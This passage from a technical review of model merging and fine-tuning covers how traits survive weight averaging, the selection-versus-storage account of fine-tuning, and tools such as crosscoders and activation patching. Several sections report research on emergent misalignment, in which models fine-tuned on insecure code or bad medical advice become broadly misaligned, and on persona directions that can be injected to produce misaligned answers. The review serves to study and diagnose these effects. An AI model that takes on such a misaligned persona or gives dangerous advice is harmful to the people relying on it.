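| Merged by task arithmetic | 53.6% | 1,769 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 58.3% | 3,817 |

The merged model has 84% of the reasoning model's accuracy gain but only 15% of its extra output length. Solving these problems is therefore largely separable from writing long outputs, though some of the accuracy gain may come from learning the answer format the tests expect.

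### Shared traits persist and unshared ones fade

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) proposed in *Fuse to Forget*, an early study of small models, that merging preserves what the models share and erases what only one of them has. They trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative and planted shortcuts in the data, such as a special token that gave away the answer. Each model learned its shortcut almost perfectly. When they averaged the weights of two models with different shortcuts equally, both shortcuts disappeared, but accuracy on ordinary reviews did not fall. A shortcut that both models had learned survived with a small loss.

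Zaman and colleagues averaged six models, each with a different shortcut. This removed nearly all trace of the shortcuts and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary reviews. They also merged two tweet classifiers, one biased by the author's age and one by gender. Merging reduced the gap between the age-biased model's predictions for young and old authors from 0.185 to 0.063, while accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 87.1%.

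Dilution explains much of this. When M models are averaged and k of them share a change, the merged model keeps k/M of it. Zaman and colleagues' experiment on memorised text fits this arithmetic. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, of which 1,000 were common to all three. On their memorisation measure, the original GPT-2 scores 1.00, and lower scores mean more memorisation. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles. The merged model scored 0.24 on the common articles and about 0.66 on articles used to train only one copy. Merging therefore weakened memorisation of the unshared articles without erasing it, which matters to anyone hoping to use merging to protect private data.

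Models can also share a behaviour that has a different cause in each. In one pair, the first model's rule was simple enough that it also solved every item in the test for the second model's rule. Zaman and colleagues think one rule replaces the other partway along the path between the two models, but a test that either rule can pass would barely show the change.

In a later test with emergent misalignment, Zhou and Rodolà found that two misaligned adapters keep nearly all their broad misalignment when mixed, while mixing a misaligned adapter with a harmless one removes it. Dilution also removed broad misalignment faster than the narrow behaviour the adapters learned directly, such as giving bad medical advice. When the harmless adapter's share was 0.4, the medical version of Qwen2.5-14B kept 37% of its narrow misalignment and 10% of its broad misalignment. The narrow trait lasted significantly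 longer in 22 of 28 combinations of model and mixing share, and the broad trait lasted significantly longer in none.

Zhou and Rodolà conclude that the weight change stores the narrow trait more redundantly, but the rates alone don't establish this. If an adapter added 8 to the log-odds of a bad answer on every prompt, with medical prompts starting at −6 and general ones at −9, medical prompts would still get bad answers more often.

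| Prompts | Rate with the full change | Rate with 70% of the change | Share of the rate kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 88% | 40% | 46% |
| General | 27% | 3% | 12% |

The broad trait fades faster here even though the same change produces both. It simply starts further from the tipping point.

Their direct test of redundancy has a similar problem. They kept a random subset of the entries in an adapter's weight change and set the rest to zero, apparently without scaling up the remaining entries the way DARE does. When they kept half the entries, 1% of the broad misalignment remained in both Qwen and Llama, the same as after halving the adapter's strength. A random half of a change may therefore act much like the whole change at half strength. Keeping the largest quarter of the entries preserved 74% of the broad misalignment in Qwen and 57% in Llama, so the large entries matter most.

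The merging method also affects how much of a trait survives. With a harmless partner at a share of 0.1, Qwen kept 85% of its broad misalignment under linear merging and 86% under DARE, but 48% under TIES and 55% under DARE with TIES. The two methods that use TIES are designed to reduce interference, but they removed more of the trait than linear merging did, probably because they use a vote on signs.

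### Merging a dozen public models

Fine-tuned models on public sites are less controlled than pairs made for an experiment, because their training data overlap and their goals may conflict. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) studied 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen3 models. They merged up to 12 versions at a time with six methods and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks.

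Only a quarter of the individual versions beat their starting model, and the versions scored 1.1 points lower than it on average. Merging all 12 by task arithmetic raised the score by an average of 1.0 point over the starting model, and every merger of six or more versions improved on it. For three of the four starting models, the merger of all 12 also beat the best individual version. TIES gained only 0.1 points on average at 12 versions. Two methods that rearrange the weight differences by their singular values, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, lost 2.4 and 5.4 points.

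This is roughly what Zaman and colleagues' proposal would predict if the versions share some improvements but each has its own damage. The comparison of methods is less clear because the methods moved the weights different distances from the starting model. Hitit and colleagues scaled the TIES change by 0.1 and the task arithmetic change by 1, after tuning both, and the two worst methods moved the weights much further than the others did. Comparing the methods at equal distances would help show whether the method or the distance causes the losses.

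An average over general benchmarks also doesn't show which specialist model's skills survived. It is even less informative about traits such as refusing or flattering, which could change completely while the score rises by a point.

### Looking inside merged models

A merged model could stop showing a trait in its responses but keep the internal mechanism that produced it. Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, looked for such leftover mechanisms in a one-layer language model. They trained it on English and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple children's stories. They merged the copies with SLERP, choosing the interpolation point where the merged model predicted both kinds of text equally well. The merged model was 20% less accurate than each fine-tuned copy on that copy's own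 kind of text, but about 20% better than the starting model.

Horn and Elliott trained a sparse autoencoder on each model. This is an extra network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, 16 for each of the layer's 1,024 units. They counted a feature as persisting if its correlation with some feature in the next model was above 0.8 over the same text.

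By that standard, only 959 of the starting model's features persisted into either specialist. In the merged model, 1,210 features, or about 7%, matched one in a specialist. Of these, 729 had first appeared during fine-tuning and 481 were already in the starting model. Many of the oldest features tracked punctuation or code formatting. A feature for assigning values to variables survived in every model. One for handling errors in Python disappeared when the model was trained on Lua, and its closest match in the resulting model had a correlation of only 41%.

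These counts probably understate what survived. Horn and Elliott trained a new autoencoder for each model, and two autoencoders can divide the same activity into different features. Training two on the same model would show how many features fail to match for this reason alone. A surviving feature may also go unused. For example, the variable-assignment feature was still there in the model fine-tuned on children's stories, which contain no code.

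Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, made a similar comparison with larger models. They used five methods to merge the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B with its mathematics version and, separately, with its coding version. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the merged models mostly scored between their parents or below them. Sigrist and Waldis also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic properties, such as word structure and syntax, from each model's last layer. These classifiers often did better on a merged model than on either parent, especially when one parent was the mathematics version.

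The two kinds of score were only weakly related. The strongest correlations, for word structure and syntax, ranged from 0.14 to 0.33. At 0.33, one score accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. This is not very surprising, since a classifier can detect a property that the model never uses, and few of the behavioural tests depend mainly on syntax. But it means that worse answers are not good evidence that a merged model has lost information, nor is retained information good evidence that the model behaves well. The simpler methods, SLERP and linear averaging, did best on both measures.

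### Restoring safety by mixing with the original model

Diluting a fine-tuned trait by merging is useful when the trait is unwanted, such as the weaker refusal that can follow training on harmless data. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, found that merging a fine-tuned model with the one it started from largely restored refusal. They tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models fine-tuned for reasoning, medical advice, coding or tool use. In many cases, the merged model complied with harmful instructions almost as rarely as the original and matched or beat the fine-tuned model at its task. Merging also restored most of Llama's lost ability to follow instructions.

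Because one endpoint is the starting model, the mixture is θ₀ + λΔ, the same fine-tuning at reduced strength. As with the diluted misaligned adapters, halving the change can remove far more than half of the unwanted behaviour. If most of the skill appears at small λ, as in the mathematics and medicine models described earlier, the mixture loses little of it. The recovery of safety doesn't show that safety has its own location in the weights, because the mixture weakens every effect of fine-tuning together.

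Farn and colleagues chose λ by performance on the task, so the method needs no safety data. They fine-tuned only on harmless data and tested only direct harmful requests, not the disguised attacks Choudhary and colleagues used. If the fine-tuning data had contained bad medical advice, Zhou and Rodolà's results suggest that mixing would remove broad misalignment before it removed the bad advice. A developer who then checked the model only with general questions could conclude that it was safe while it still gave patients dangerous answers.

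## Whether the weight change stores a trait or selects one the model already had

Zhou and Rodolà diluted misaligned adapters and found that halving a weight change can remove nearly all of a trait. This would make sense if the weight change selects a behaviour the model could already produce rather than storing the trait itself, because half the change may be too weak to select it.

### The two hypotheses

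Let a(x) be what the weight change adds to the model's internal state at some layer when the input is x. Under the storage hypothesis, the weight change contains the computation for the trait, so a(x) supplies something the starting model could not have worked out from x. Under the selection hypothesis, the starting model already contains the computation, and a(x) only moves the model into a state where that computation controls the response. In the simplest case of selection, a(x) is the same vector for every input, so any difference between the responses to two inputs comes from the original weights.

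| | Storage predicts | Selection predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Small edits | An edit must grow with the amount of content | A few numbers can bring out a complex trait |
| Transfer | The trait appears mainly on what the training data covered | The trait extends to new inputs, and the same push may work in related models |
| Abruptness | Separate pieces of content can appear at different values of λ | Many prompts can change together once the push is strong enough |

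The predictions about abruptness are the least decisive. Selecting an existing trait can still produce a gradual rise, because some prompts need a larger weight change than others before the trait appears. Stored items could also appear together if they all depend on one trigger.

Fine-tuning can both store a trait and select one the model already had. For example, a model may already be able to look up an entry in a table and need fine-tuning only to supply the table.

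### Splitting the effect of a LoRA

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, split what a LoRA adds into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. If a matrix receives an input z and the average input is μ, then

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The first term is the shared part. The second averages to zero over the inputs.

They trained rank-8 LoRAs on 18 models from seven families, with up to 27 billion weights. They used 17 tasks with labelled answers, such as science questions, and nine behaviours. Four behaviours were traits: answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points. Three were transformations of the input, such as returning its last word. The other two, a letter cipher and a table assigning a word to each letter, were arbitrary rules that no model could have known.

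The table shows how much of the improvement over the starting model remained when Gröger and colleagues ran each LoRA with only one of its two parts.

| | Shared part only | Varying part only |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Letter cipher | 84% | 33% |
| Lookup table | 64% | 19% |

The shared part works best where the model plausibly had the ability already and worst on the lookup table, as the selection hypothesis predicts. The update also mattered mainly while the model processed the prompt. On six tasks and behaviours, switching it on only for the prompt kept 83% of the gain, compared with 12% when it was on only for the generated tokens.

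But the first row is poor evidence that LoRAs rely on the shared part for tasks, since the varying part alone keeps 61% of the gain. Other ways of removing the shared part left more of the gain. The LoRAs kept 84% when the researchers estimated one shared part for the last token of the prompt and another for the earlier tokens, and removed each only where it applied. Removing everything the LoRAs added along the shared direction left 75%.

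Either part alone can produce most of the accuracy gain because accuracy has a ceiling, so once one part has made right answers likely, the other can add little. The shared part is therefore nearly sufficient for the gain on the tasks, but not necessary. The case that it is necessary is stronger for traits, where only a third of the gain remains without it.

It is also not very surprising that a LoRA pushes most inputs the same way, because the inputs to a matrix have a lot in common and even a random matrix does much the same thing to all of them. On the tasks, the change in the internal state for each input had an average cosine of 0.91 with the shared change, compared with 0.84 for a LoRA with random weights. Suppose the inputs are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the LoRA multiplies the first number by 0.1 and the second by 0.2 before adding them. It produces 1.2 and 0.8, which are mostly the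 same even though the LoRA gives more weight to the number that varies.

### One vector per layer

In a more direct test, Gröger and colleagues froze each model and trained only one constant vector per layer, which they added to the layer's output at every token. They call this a shift adapter. For a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, the adapter has 43,008 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA.

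Across the 17 tasks, the starting models averaged 62.0%, the LoRAs 74.5% and the shift adapters 74.6%. When one method solved a question that the starting model had missed, the other method also solved it 82% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two LoRAs trained with different random seeds agreed equally often. A shift adapter trained on one task did not improve the other tasks, so it wasn't just making the model better at answering questions in general.

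This is the strongest evidence for selection on these tasks, because a shift adapter adds nothing that depends on the input. It doesn't prove that an ordinary LoRA works the same way, though the LoRA's shared part had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the shift adapter's vectors, compared with 0.06 for a random LoRA.

Gröger and colleagues produced the pirate examples by telling the model, in a system prompt, to answer like a pirate. They then trained the same model to give those answers without the prompt. The model could already display any trait taught this way, so the experiment can't show how a weight change would produce a trait that no prompt brings out.

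Even when a model has a behaviour, the vector that selects it can be hard to find. The usual steering methods compute a vector from differences in internal states instead of training it. Across the nine behaviours, the best of these methods scored 0.17 on average, compared with 0.68 for the shift adapter. A steering vector's failure to produce a trait is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

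### New content has to go somewhere

A constant vector can store information too. The LoRA's shared part did worst on the lookup table, but a shift adapter trained directly on that table learned it well. Failure on new items reveals storage. When Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on only 8 of the 26 letters, the models answered 28% of prompts correctly for those letters and 0.1% for the other 18. By contrast, shift adapters trained on only eight examples of a trait reached 59% of the effect of training on 80, measured on new prompts.

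A shift adapter could store at most about 200 entries. The models learned 216 entries on average from 300-entry tables, but only 115 from 500-entry tables. LoRAs learned about 95% of a 500-entry table, even at rank 1. The LoRAs also relied less on their shared part as the table grew. That part kept 76% of the gain at 100 entries and 14% at 500.

In another experiment, Gröger and colleagues separated the lookup operation from the table entries. They trained 24 shift adapters on different tables and averaged them, which should cancel the entries and leave the operation. With this average in place, they trained a second set of vectors on a new table.

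| Vectors added | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Operation only | An invented entry, in 98% of answers |
| Entries only | Ordinary text |
| Operation and entries | An entry from the table |
| Operation and another table's entries | An entry from the other table, in 99% of answers |

Here the behaviour requires both selection and storage. Someone who tested only the stored entries would see no change in behaviour and might wrongly conclude that the weights contained nothing.

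Whether a weight change stores a trait or selects one the model already had also depends on how far pretraining has progressed. Gröger and colleagues tried to make early checkpoints of OLMo 2, a model with seven billion weights, answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai. The table shows how many of these writing systems each method produced.

| | After 9 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
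|---|---|---|
| Full LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| LoRA, shared part only | 0 | 37–40 |
| LoRA, varying part only | 0 | 0 |
| Shift adapter | 7–8 | 38–41 |

They conclude that the model develops an ability between these checkpoints that a constant vector can then select, and that the LoRA can add what is missing before then. But they trained each adapter on answers to only 160 questions, which seems too few to teach a language from nothing. The early LoRA may also have been selecting an ability the model already had, using an adjustment that had to vary with the input. If so, the failure of a constant vector doesn't show that a weight change stores the behaviour.

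A cleaner case involves rules such as classifying a made-up list by the remainder when its number of vowels is divided by 3. A simple classifier could not read the answer from the internal states of the unmodified models, and shift adapters scored 36% and 37% on two of them, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Rank-64 LoRAs reached 52% and 55%, so they had apparently built a new ability, though a weak one.

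### What happens on a path into the region

Gröger and colleagues scaled and rotated the trained shift vectors for all nine behaviours to test how far the vectors could change before the behaviours disappeared. At least half of the gain remained at 0.61 to 1.86 times the trained strength, and at rotations of up to 50°. At least 90% remained at 0.80 to 1.34 times the trained strength, and at rotations of up to 34°.

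The limits on strength and rotation nearly coincide when measured by the vector's component in its original direction. A vector of relative strength α, rotated by an angle θ, has a component of α cos θ in that direction. At full strength and 50°, the component is 0.64, close to the lower strength limit of 0.61. For the four traits alone, half of the gain survived down to a strength of 0.70 and up to 44°, where the component is 0.72. The effect therefore depends mainly on the size of this component. The new component added by rotation matters less, unless it points towards another trait, in which case half of the effect was gone by 26°.

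A path from the starting model to the fine-tuned one has to cross the lower edge of this region. The table gives the average effect on the four traits.

| Strength of the push | Share of the effect at full strength |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 4 | None |

Most of the effect arrives in the second half of the path. But a definite edge doesn't require a sudden event inside the model. If these shares were rates, their log-odds would rise by about 1.8 between strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. The same pace would take the share to about 89% at full strength, not far from what happened. (The scores mostly measure similarity to sample answers, so this is only a rough comparison.)

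The region implies a gap between two endpoints with different traits. Suppose their pushes are orthogonal and each trait needs 70% of its push to keep half its effect. The first trait would fall below half its effect at λ = 0.3, and the second wouldn't reach half until λ = 0.7. An equal mixture would show little of either trait, even though the pushes don't oppose each other. The first trait may fade even sooner, because a trait disappears quickly when its vector turns towards another one.

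When both endpoints have the same trait, there is no gap between them where the trait is lost. Gröger and colleagues interpolated between shift vectors trained with different random seeds, testing five points on each line. At the lowest point, the median pair kept 99% of the gain.

In one model, the endpoint vectors had a cosine of only 0.13. The midpoint's component along either vector was therefore about 0.57 of that vector's length, which should be too little on its own, yet the trait hardly weakened. The effects of the two halves must have added up, as they did when Zhou and Rodolà mixed two misaligned adapters. So different directions can select the same behaviour, and the region that produces it isn't a narrow cone around a single direction.

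The regions also grew with post-training. For ten behaviours in OLMo 2, the researchers measured the share of a plane through three trained vectors where the behaviour kept at least half its peak. It was 17% near the end of the main pretraining stage, 40% in the released base model and 79% after instruction tuning. So a vector can be less precise in a chat model than in a base model and still bring out these behaviours.

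All of these measurements come from vectors added to internal states. Scaling a weight difference by λ scales what each matrix adds by the same factor only if the matrix's input stays the same, and in a deep network the inputs change. Still, the misaligned adapters that Zhou and Rodolà diluted show a similar pattern in merged weights, with most of the effect gone well before the adapter's share reaches zero.

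### Random changes that improve a model

Gan and Isola reported in 2026 that adding random noise to all the weights of a large pretrained model often makes it better at some task. They call the dense collection of improved models around the original a neural thicket. The improvement is hard to explain if the weight change has to contain the skill, because random noise contains none.

Gröger and colleagues offer an explanation based on selection. If the region of weights that brings out a behaviour is wide, a random change will sometimes land in it. To test this, they made 300 versions of each model by adding random noise at several levels, kept the 20 that scored best on a few problems and retested them on others. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, an average of a fifth of the retested versions were still clearly better than the original model. The share was 87% for two of the 18 models and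 at most 3% for ten.

On the nine behaviours, success was much rarer, at 1.3%, but it rose with the size of the region, from zero among the combinations of model and behaviour with the narrowest regions to 17% among those with the widest. No random version of any model learned to answer in French or like a pirate, although every model could be trained to do so with one vector per layer.

The explanation is probably incomplete. For the improved mathematics models, the change in internal state had a median cosine of 0.23 with the change made by a trained shift adapter, an angle of about 77°. That is far outside the 50° limit for the nine behaviours, although that limit applies to the added vectors, not to the changes they cause. The random versions and the trained adapter had 1.36 times as many newly solved problems in common as chance would give. The random versions may have reached similar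 behaviour through different internal changes, and some might just have become better at finishing their answers.

### A persona that exists before the bad advice

Emergent misalignment is a plausible example of selection, because a few thousand examples of insecure code contain no opinions about dictators. The model may already be able to write as a reckless or malicious character, and fine-tuning may only make that character the default.

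Nadaf looked for such a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning on bad data. The model processed the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in the model's internal states reflected only the description of the speaker. For each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code), Nadaf kept the four directions in which these differences were largest.

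The four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random subspaces of the same size would overlap by 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801, but about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the style subspace.

Adding the persona subspace to the untouched model's internal state produced misaligned answers, and the rate rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% as more of it was added. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The highest rate was well above the 27.7% measured in a model fine-tuned on bad advice. No weight had changed, so the model must already have contained what it needed to write these answers.

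This is good evidence that fine-tuning can select a trait the model already had, but it is less clear that fine-tuning works only this way. Blocking the subspace throughout training prevented misalignment, as described earlier, but blocking it in an already misaligned model removed only 36% of the misalignment. Once the trait has formed, it may also affect the output from outside that subspace.

The evidence that fine-tuning uses the persona from the start is also fairly weak. Nadaf computed how the first training step would change the model's preference for misaligned answers. For 69% of the groups of prompts, a step on insecure code raised this preference more than a step on the same code presented as educational. But the difference was only about 7% of the rise common to both, and ordinary chat data raised the preference more than the insecure code did.

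Nadaf worked with one instruction-tuned model, so alignment training could have created the persona subspace. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from a fine-tuned version of a larger Qwen2.5 instruct model and added it to the corresponding base model, which had no instruction tuning. Averaged over transplants from different training runs, including some in the opposite direction, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that some of the mechanism existed before instruction tuning.

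They also found cosines of only 0.03 to 0.27 between the misalignment directions for code, medicine, finance and sport after correcting for directions in which all of the model's internal states vary strongly. For finance and sport, the correction reduced the cosine from 0.57 to 0.04. Nadaf's comparison with random subspaces doesn't make this correction, so the core the domains share may be smaller than an overlap of 0.513 implies.

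### The same data with two training methods

Whether fine-tuning selects a persona can depend on how freely training can change the weights. Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and counted misaligned answers to general questions.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
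| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

After training on insecure code with LoRA, the weight change was concentrated along the misalignment direction at 3.7 times the level expected by chance. With full fine-tuning, the concentration was 1.4 times the chance level, about the same as after training on secure code. Full fine-tuning still taught the model to write insecure code, and misalignment did not rise temporarily at any checkpoint.

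Drake and Eberstadt propose that a method with little capacity uses the existing persona because fitting the data that way takes little capacity, while a method with more capacity can build a dedicated circuit for insecure code and leave the persona alone. Bad medical advice is closer to general misalignment, so learning it makes the model broadly misaligned under either method. In the terms used here, LoRA selected a persona that came with broad misalignment, while full fine-tuning stored the narrow skill.

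Results at different ranks fit this account. As the LoRA rank increased from 1 to 64, broad misalignment fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, while insecure code became more common, though not steadily. But the higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data more closely, so rank was not the only difference. The same experiment on models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no such pattern. A useful test would be to train a shift adapter, which has even less capacity than a rank-1 LoRA, on insecure code. If this account is right, the adapter should make the 32-billion-weight model broadly misaligned.

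Some of the measurements also depend on how the misalignment direction is defined. The concentration in LoRA's weight change disappeared when the direction was a persona vector built without any misaligned model. However, adding that vector to the untouched instruct model made 11.5% of its answers misaligned, while the original direction at the same strength produced no misaligned answers in 800. The two vectors overlap only modestly, so several directions may produce misalignment, each better suited to some models than to others.

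The direction does matter in full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from its internal states reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction or the direction found with insecure code had no such effect.

Intervening during training gave the opposite result. When Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from the misalignment direction during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-weight model and from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7-billion one. They attribute this to training compensating by moving the weights further in the direction they were subtracting. Steering towards the direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code produced no extra misalignment. So even if a vector selects a trait in a finished model, its effect there does not reliably predict its effect during training.

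### From internal states back to weights

Most of the evidence for selection concerns internal states, whereas merging and interpolation change weights. Of the 18 models that Gröger and colleagues studied, 13 have no bias terms, which are weights that add the same constant for every input. A shift adapter therefore adds parameters that these models lack, so the result is not a point in their original weight space. Their weight matrices can produce a nearly constant shift only because the inputs have so much in common.

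Many different weight changes can give the same push. Even orthogonal changes can have identical effects on the inputs a model actually receives, as an earlier example showed. Two models could therefore select the same trait in the same way without any similarity that a cosine between their weight differences would reveal. (The weights can also agree, as Arturi and colleagues reported for emergent misalignment in 2025.)

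Two methods may supply different vectors to a model and still lead to similar internal states. Gröger and colleagues compared LoRAs with examples given in the prompt. On four of the tasks, the vectors from the two methods were almost orthogonal at every layer, but the resulting changes in the internal state became more alike from layer to layer, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.74 near the end.

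Nadaf tested directly whether a finding about internal states also holds for weights. Blocking the persona subspace in the internal states during training had prevented misalignment completely. In a separate experiment, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream and stopped their updates from writing along that subspace. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

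One explanation is that the update changes directions outside the persona subspace, and these changes cause the original weights to write along it. The update would then be selecting a trait the model already had, even though the weight change looks unrelated to that trait. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so the comparison isn't perfect.

Editing the weights afterwards didn't work either. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from what those matrices could write, then injected it into the edited model's internal state. The preference for misaligned answers returned at the same dose as before the edit. When Nadaf extracted the persona again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay in the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

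When fine-tuning selects a trait the model already had, undoing the weight change reverses the selection but leaves the underlying computation in the original weights, where a prompt or another round of fine-tuning could select it again.

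## Using an abrupt change to find the mechanism behind a trait

If fine-tuning often selects a computation that the model already had, the weight change alone won't explain how a trait works. Researchers also have to look at what the model computes. An abrupt change on the path between two models seems a good place to look, because two almost identical models behave very differently there. The argument has four premises:

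1. Interpolation produces many nearly identical models cheaply.
2. An abrupt change places the trait between two of them.
3. Comparing the internals of those two models isolates what changed.
4. The trained endpoint uses the same mechanism.

### Cheap to make, costly to test

The first premise is mostly true. Mixing two models takes a little arithmetic per weight and no training, and the result can be a good model. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of how efficiently models reason, mixes Qwen3-4B Thinking and Instruct at λ = 0.6, which cuts average output by more than 55%, to 12,092 tokens.

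Testing takes most of the compute. At λ = 0.5, Wu and colleagues sampled 1,920 responses averaging 11,189 tokens on AIME'25 alone, or about 21 million tokens for a single point on the path.

Very small steps in λ can also cause rounding errors. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values near 0.02 are spaced about 0.00012 apart. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes a weight by less than 0.002, so moving λ by 0.01 changes it by less than 0.00002. Rounding then leaves most weights of that size unchanged and moves the rest to a neighbouring value, several times farther than intended. A fine sweep needs 32-bit weights because rounding could otherwise cause small jumps.

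### What separates two neighbouring models

Programmers often find a bug by testing old versions of a program until they reach the first faulty one. This works because each version changes different lines. On an interpolation path, every step changes every weight, always in the same proportions:

θ(0.54) − θ(0.44) = 0.1 × (θ₂ − θ₁) = θ(0.34) − θ(0.24)

Comparing interpolated models closer to the jump never narrows down which weights matter, because the difference in weights between two neighbouring models is a scaled-down copy of the difference between the endpoints.

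Small steps do make it easier to divide the credit between layers. Suppose the gap between two token scores depends on how far two layers have moved, a and b, each from 0 to 1:

gap = −8 + 4a + 4b + 8ab

On the path, a and b both equal λ, and the gap crosses zero at about λ = 0.62.

| Step | Effect of moving a alone | Effect of moving b alone | Effect of moving both | Share explained by the separate effects |
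|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 to 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 50% |
| λ = 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.84 | 96% |

Over the whole path, half of the effect comes from the two layers strengthening each other, so the effect can't simply be divided between them. Between neighbouring points, the layers' separate effects add up to nearly the whole change, but the resulting division holds only at that point on the path. For example, moving a alone from 0 to 0.1 adds just 0.4.

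Experiments are also easier on the steep part of the curve. A change inside the model that adds 1 to the log-odds of a trait raises a rate of 50% to 73%, which researchers can detect with a few hundred responses, but it raises a rate of 0.1% only to 0.27%, which they can't detect with that many. This advantage exists even if nothing unusual happens inside the model at the jump. It disappears for a trait that depends on one token, because researchers can then read the log-odds directly at any λ.

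The second premise is weaker than it looks, because the log-odds test showed that a rate can jump while the model shifts steadily. Prompts can also switch at different values of λ, so two models may bracket the trait on one prompt but not on another. The best solution is to look for a bracket on each prompt separately rather than one for the whole trait.

A jump in a trait may also come from general degradation of the model. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) scaled up LoRA changes until the models degraded. For 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value correlated at 0.86 with a threshold that the paper measured layer by layer. These thresholds correlated at 0.88 to 0.93 across training seeds. Many unrelated traits could change near such a point, and the change would recur with a new seed. Checking whether ordinary text prediction gets worse at the same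 point as the jump would help rule out general degradation, especially when extrapolating.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

The third premise depends on the tools for comparing internals. A model's internal state at one token is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder turns the state a into a longer list of features f, then rebuilds the state from them:

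f = relu(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Training makes the rebuilt state â close to a while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each feature's direction is its column in W_dec. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, and test it by adding its direction to the model's state.

Researchers can compare two models by running both on the same texts, encoding their internal states with a single autoencoder, and ranking the features by how much their average activity differs. Using a single autoencoder avoids the mismatched features that complicated Horn and Elliott's comparison.

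But an autoencoder trained on the first model may have no feature for something that only the second one represents. A crosscoder avoids this by learning from both models, A and B, at once:

f = relu(W_enc^A a^A + W_enc^B a^B + b_enc)

â^A = W_dec^A f + b_dec^A

â^B = W_dec^B f + b_dec^B

The two models share the list f, but each has its own decoder. If a feature's column is large in W_dec^B and close to zero in W_dec^A, the feature belongs to model B alone. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) used a crosscoder on a DeepSeek reasoning model and its Llama base to look for features that control when the reasoning model writes "wait".

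Training a crosscoder takes a lot of data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of internal states for each pair of models. Standard crosscoders can also miss small changes, because training rewards them more for describing the many features that the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested this on ten models with narrow fine-tuning. Three existing versions found a feature behind the new behaviour in six, five and four of the models. A version that reserves capacity for differences found such a feature in all ten.

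Neighbouring mixtures would be even harder to compare with a crosscoder, because there would be very few differences to find. It makes more sense to train one autoencoder on states from both endpoints and apply it to every mixture.

### Swapping activations between models

Features that differ between two models may not cause the difference in behaviour. To test for causes, researchers copy internal states from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the basic version, activation patching, with three runs of one model. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and in the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the state at one layer and token with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied state carried the relevant information.

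With two models, the prompt stays the same and the states cross from one model to the other. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps one layer at a time between a base model and its tuned version, and scores each swap by the change in

log p(preferred response) − log p(rejected response)

*Weight Patching* (2026) points out that such a swap identifies where information starts to affect the output. The weights that produce the information may sit in an earlier layer.

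Researchers can also swap the KV cache, the numbers that a model stores for each earlier token and that its attention layers use to produce later ones. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, exchanged caches between three models of four to eight billion weights and LoRA versions of them with 12 different behaviours. Giving an original model the fine-tuned version's cache transferred habits such as answering in German and, to a substantial degree, misalignment. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did on its own, but it gave them 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache. Capabilities such as extracting records from text mostly didn't transfer.

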